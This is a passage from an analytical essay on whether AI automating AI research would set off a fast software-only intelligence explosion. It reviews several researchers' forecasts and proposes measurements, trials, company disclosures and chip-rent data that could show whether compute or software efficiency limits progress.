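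Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more skeptical of the acceleration than of the automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, published in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

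Erdil argues that the loop would have to continue through many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and real-world data, and he sees too little evidence that it could. That is a reasonable reading of the research so far, since published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. Kokotajlo replies that today's weaknesses, such as how much data models need to learn, would disappear quickly once AI did all the research.

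The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moved towards Kokotajlo's view in November. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI went from struggling with school math competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years.

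Patel argues that AI research suits these systems even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want new theories as well as answers, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a method works. Progress in AI often comes from persistence and from combining known ideas. Sholto Douglas, a friend of Patel's in the field, believes researchers could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

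The comparison with mathematics is weakest on the compute needed to test an idea. Checking a proof by computer takes little, but a new training method may need a large run before anyone knows whether it works. If small tests are usually enough, mathematics is a good guide and something like the first case becomes plausible. If they aren't, AI systems could produce far more good ideas than a company has the compute to test.

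In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeats that current models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive. He doesn't claim that they can do most office work.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect people and organisations to set the pace of AI's effects. They think AI will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

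Their view is compatible with rapid progress inside a company and slow change outside it. But people could also slow the research itself. If they still did a tenth of the work, and did it no faster than before, Amdahl's law would limit research to ten times its original speed, however many AI researchers the company had. The doubling time in the first case would never fall below about 23 days, instead of shrinking to nine, and it would lengthen as ideas became harder to find.

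## Measurements that would show which side dominates

In the fourth scenario, a company that gets no new chips stays ahead of its previous trend for almost two years before it falls behind. Rapid progress alone therefore can't show which side dominates. The table lists measurements that would differ depending on which claim is correct.

| Measurement | If compute gates progress | If efficiency outruns compute | Evidence so far |
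|---|---|---|---|
| Time for efficiency to double on fixed hardware | gets longer | gets shorter | no leading company has held its hardware fixed |
| Output of research teams with very little compute | almost nothing | a useful fraction of normal | no randomised trial |
| Small-scale improvements retried at large scale | many fail | most still work | mixed, from a few methods |
| Loss at a given amount of training compute | stops falling when runs stop growing | falls faster each year | companies publish loss by date |
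| Share of research compute that runs AI researchers, once they do most of the work | falls as they get cheaper | rises as they get cheaper | rising, but AI is still replacing people |
| Time from idea to result | levels off at the time experiments take | keeps shrinking | unpublished |
| Cost of a fixed task while chip rents rise | falls slowly or rises | falls faster each year | falling quickly |
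| Efficiency of companies with few chips | slips behind | keeps up | mixed |

### Experiments that outsiders could run

In their 2025 article, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued that researchers had already learned most of what they could by applying theory and statistics to existing data, and would now learn more from experiments. One of their proposals is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each researcher improves the software. Random assignment would help separate the effect of compute from that of talent, since the companies with the most chips also tend to attract the best researchers.

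In the formula for research effort, the key quantity is the ratio of labour to compute, so such a trial could take compute away from a team instead of adding researchers. This would test the same thing at much lower cost. The table shows how fast a team with reduced compute would work compared with a fully equipped one, with α at 0.5.

| ρ | A tenth of the compute | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
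| −0.5 | 23% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| −0.2 | 28% | 6% | 1% |
| 0 | 32% | 10% | 3.2% |

A mild cut in compute would reveal little unless many teams took part. Suppose the results of equally equipped teams typically differ by a factor of two. If the smaller compute budget were a tenth of the larger, the trial would need about 77 teams on each budget to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ρ of −0.5 from a ρ of 0. With a budget a hundredth as large, it would need about seven teams on each.

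α is also unknown, so a team that works at 3.3% of normal speed might have a ρ of 0 and an α of 0.74 rather than a ρ below 0. The trial therefore needs at least one intermediate budget to distinguish these cases. If ρ is 0, every tenfold cut reduces output by the same proportion, whereas if ρ is below 0, each cut reduces it by a larger proportion than the last.

Copies of a single AI agent would make good subjects because they start out equally able and cost far less than people. But a team with little compute may develop methods that help only tiny models, so the organisers would have to score every team's method on models of the same larger size.

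Ho and Whitfill also wanted experiments on how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since run one at up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. The obvious next step is to repeat it at larger scales, where Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less.

**Rerunning old methods** at larger sizes would be cheap by the industry's standards. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate their comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by a factor of more than 10,000 in compute. A run of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP takes an H100 about 1,100 hours at a quarter of its peak speed. It would cost about $3,000 at the mid-October rate of $2.74 an hour, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Fifty such runs would cost about $150,000 and reduce the extrapolation to a factor of 13. The actual cost would probably be several times higher, because LSTMs process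 text one word at a time and so make poor use of parallel chips.

If the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs keeps growing up to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, more of the past progress depended on hardware, as the compute side believes, than if the advantage levels off. Poorly tuned LSTMs could distort the comparison. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers similarly thought for a long time that an older optimiser was much worse than the standard one for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

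**Retesting small-scale findings** at large scale would show how far AI researchers can get with small tests. A funder could take 50 improvements that agents found at 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and test each at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, for about $30,000 a run. The 50 runs would cost about $1.5 million, and repeating them to rule out luck would cost more. The list should include some changes that looked useless in small models, or the trial would miss methods that only work at large scale.

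Even this is far below frontier scale. A single test as large as Grok 4's training run would cost about $1.5 billion at the same rental rate. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that very few organisations could run such experiments.

### What the companies could publish

The companies already have much of this evidence. The most useful addition would be the chart Raschka wants, which plots each base model's loss against its training compute. Pachocki and Kaplan have published loss by date, but dates are a poor guide to compute. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5.

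If a company also trained each year's recipe at several smaller sizes, the chart would show how much of the efficiency gain remained when compute stayed fixed. Public data can't be used to measure this because they include too few comparable models, as Ho and colleagues found.

A cap on training compute restricts AI development less if better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase would rather base limits on loss than on compute alone.

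Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 figures that would help to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Three of them bear directly on this dispute:

- how much less compute a given level of performance needs each year
- how a company divides its compute between training, experiments, internal use and customers
- what share of its research spending goes to compute

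Compute's share of spending is the easiest of these measurements to produce, because companies already separate compute and staff costs for budgets and taxes. It is also the easiest to misread, because it rises when AI replaces staff but also when a company runs larger experiments or pays more for chips.

How a company divides its compute is more informative, but Chan and colleagues consider this data highly sensitive because it reveals how much compute the company has compared with its rivals and how productive its research is. They suggest that governments collect it in confidence, perhaps publishing only industry totals. In 2024, many companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute.

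This figure could directly test whether labour replaces compute. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, with 20% of the research compute running the AI researchers and the rest running their experiments. Each year, the compute needed per researcher falls by a factor of three relative to the compute needed per experiment. With σ at 0.67, extra researchers are of little use without more experiments, so the company moves most of the freed compute to experiments, and the researchers' share falls to about 8% after three years. With σ at 1.5, the company runs so many more researchers that their share rises to about 57% over the same period.

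OpenAI's recent surge in internal inference isn't evidence for either side yet, because its agents are still taking over work from people. The test would also fail if experiments became cheaper as quickly as AI researchers did, because their relative price wouldn't change.

**Time from idea to result** runs from when someone proposes a change to when the team adopts or drops it. A company could record both dates and split the time between them into coding, waiting for chips, running the experiment and reviewing the result. This measure isn't among the 14 figures, though Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers spend their day. Suppose an idea once took 20 days, with 8 for coding, 10 for waiting for chips and running experiments, and 2 for review. If AI cuts the coding to one day, the total falls to 13 days, and 10 of those still go to waiting for chips and running experiments.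 If compute is the limit, the total won't fall much below 10 days however good the agents become. If efficiency gains dominate, those 10 days will shrink too, because researchers will need fewer or smaller experiments.

A company might also use the time it saves to run bigger experiments, so the average could stay the same while research improved. The company would need to report the size of its experiments and how many led to an adopted change.

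These figures come from the companies, which might understate automation for fear of regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check the figures. They also warn that AI could take over nearly all the research without speeding it up much if one task still needed people. Once AI could do that task too, progress might jump while the published figures barely changed.

### Chip rents

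Rental prices for AI chips are public and change every week. Benjamin Todd argues in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that rapid software progress should raise these prices, because customers will pay more for an hour on a chip if it can do more valuable work. He estimates that an H100 can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. American office workers earn around $50 an hour, while an H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in 2026, when Todd was writing, so rents could rise a long way if AI became a full substitute for these workers.

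Chip rents had been falling by about 30% a year as more efficient chips came out. Todd found that they then rose by 30% in four months. The rise might have been the start of a trend, or a temporary effect of the popularity of Anthropic's coding and office agents.

The shortage of memory chips would also raise chip rental prices. Both sides therefore predict expensive chips, one because software makes each chip more useful and the other because chips are scarce.

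The cost of a fixed task helps distinguish the two sides. Suppose chip rents rise by 30% in a year. The cost of the task also rises by 30% if software doesn't improve, but it falls by 57% if software lets each chip do three times as much work. In 2026 the price of a given level of AI performance kept falling quickly while rents rose, which shows that software was improving fast. It doesn't show that software would keep improving without new chips, because the AI companies' researchers had more machines to work with all year.

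The measured price change also depends on the choice of price series. EconoTimes found a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour for H100s in the week when actual rentals cost $2.74. That 29% difference is about as large as the rise that caught Todd's attention. Price changes over short periods are also unreliable. In one week of November, the rent for Nvidia's B200 rose 4.7% while that for the closely related B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

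### Companies with fewer chips

American export controls have created a rough natural experiment by restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by some months, but that delay shows little about whether compute is the limit unless we also know how much compute each side used.

If a Chinese company is six months behind a leader whose effective compute grows ninefold a year, it has a third of the leader's effective compute. Its methods are as efficient as the leader's if it also trains with a third of the leader's physical compute, but more than three times as efficient if it trains with a tenth.

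If a lack of compute limits the discovery of better methods, Chinese companies should fall further behind in efficiency as the gap in chips widens; otherwise, they should keep up. But they can also copy published methods, train on the output of American models and rent chips abroad, so a steady lag might only show that copying is easy.

The source of new ideas would be better evidence than the lag. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software progress comes mostly from companies with a lot of compute, or from the same few researchers wherever they work. The Muon optimiser is evidence for the second possibility, since it came from the NanoGPT speedrun, which runs on eight chips.

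Magic, a small American company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The run used around half the pretraining compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and cost roughly $0.5 million. With ten times as much compute as that run, Magic's recipe clearly beat every openly available base model at predicting text.

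If training efficiency triples each year, a 50-fold gain takes about three and a half years. Magic evidently found much better methods despite a shortage of chips, which is good evidence for the efficiency side. But OpenAI and Anthropic may be keeping equally good methods secret. Magic's larger run was also about 300 times smaller than Grok 4's, so the advantage might shrink or grow at frontier scale. The dispute also depends as much on how much compute Magic used to find its methods as on how much it needed to apply them.

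**Delayed data centres** could provide another test, because construction problems have little to do with the quality of a company's research. If a delay halved a company's planned compute for six months, then with ρ at 0 and α at two-thirds, its research would slow to 63% of the planned speed. Efficiency would grow about 1.4-fold over those six months instead of 1.7-fold, ending about a fifth lower than planned. Present methods of measuring efficiency are far too rough to detect that difference, so researchers would need to combine data from many delays or find one that lasted for years.

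### How long a lead would have to last

A year or two of fast progress can have many causes. gw attributes OpenAI's recent fall in loss to a backlog of human research, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic sped up by adopting a method its rival already used. Either would speed up progress temporarily without creating a self-sustaining loop.

Even when AI progress has clearly accelerated, the shape of the acceleration is uncertain. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to measures of AI ability, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. For the three measures that had sped up, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures nearly as well. Curves that fit the past data about equally well give vastly different forecasts for the next few years.

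The NanoGPT speedrun shows that a trend measured over only a few doublings can mislead, even on fixed hardware. Until March 2026, the record speed doubled every 4.4 months on average. Over the next seven months it doubled only about once, which looked like a slowdown, but then a single idea increased it sixfold.

The table gives a rough estimate of how many doublings in efficiency researchers would need to observe to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling times are getting shorter or longer. The estimate assumes that efficiency starts out tripling each year, that hardware stays fixed, and that researchers can measure each doubling time to within about 30%.

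| True value of r | Each doubling takes | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.82 times as long as the last | 7 | 2.6 years |
| 1.1 | 0.94 times | 13 | 5.8 years |
| 0.9 | 1.08 times | 12 | 12 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 5 | 6.2 years |

Estimates of r cluster around 1, where the wait is longest. Hardware is also growing, so researchers would first have to subtract its contribution, which adds more error. But if AI has already doubled the speed of research, each of these times is half as long, and researchers could detect a strongly self-sustaining loop in about 16 months.
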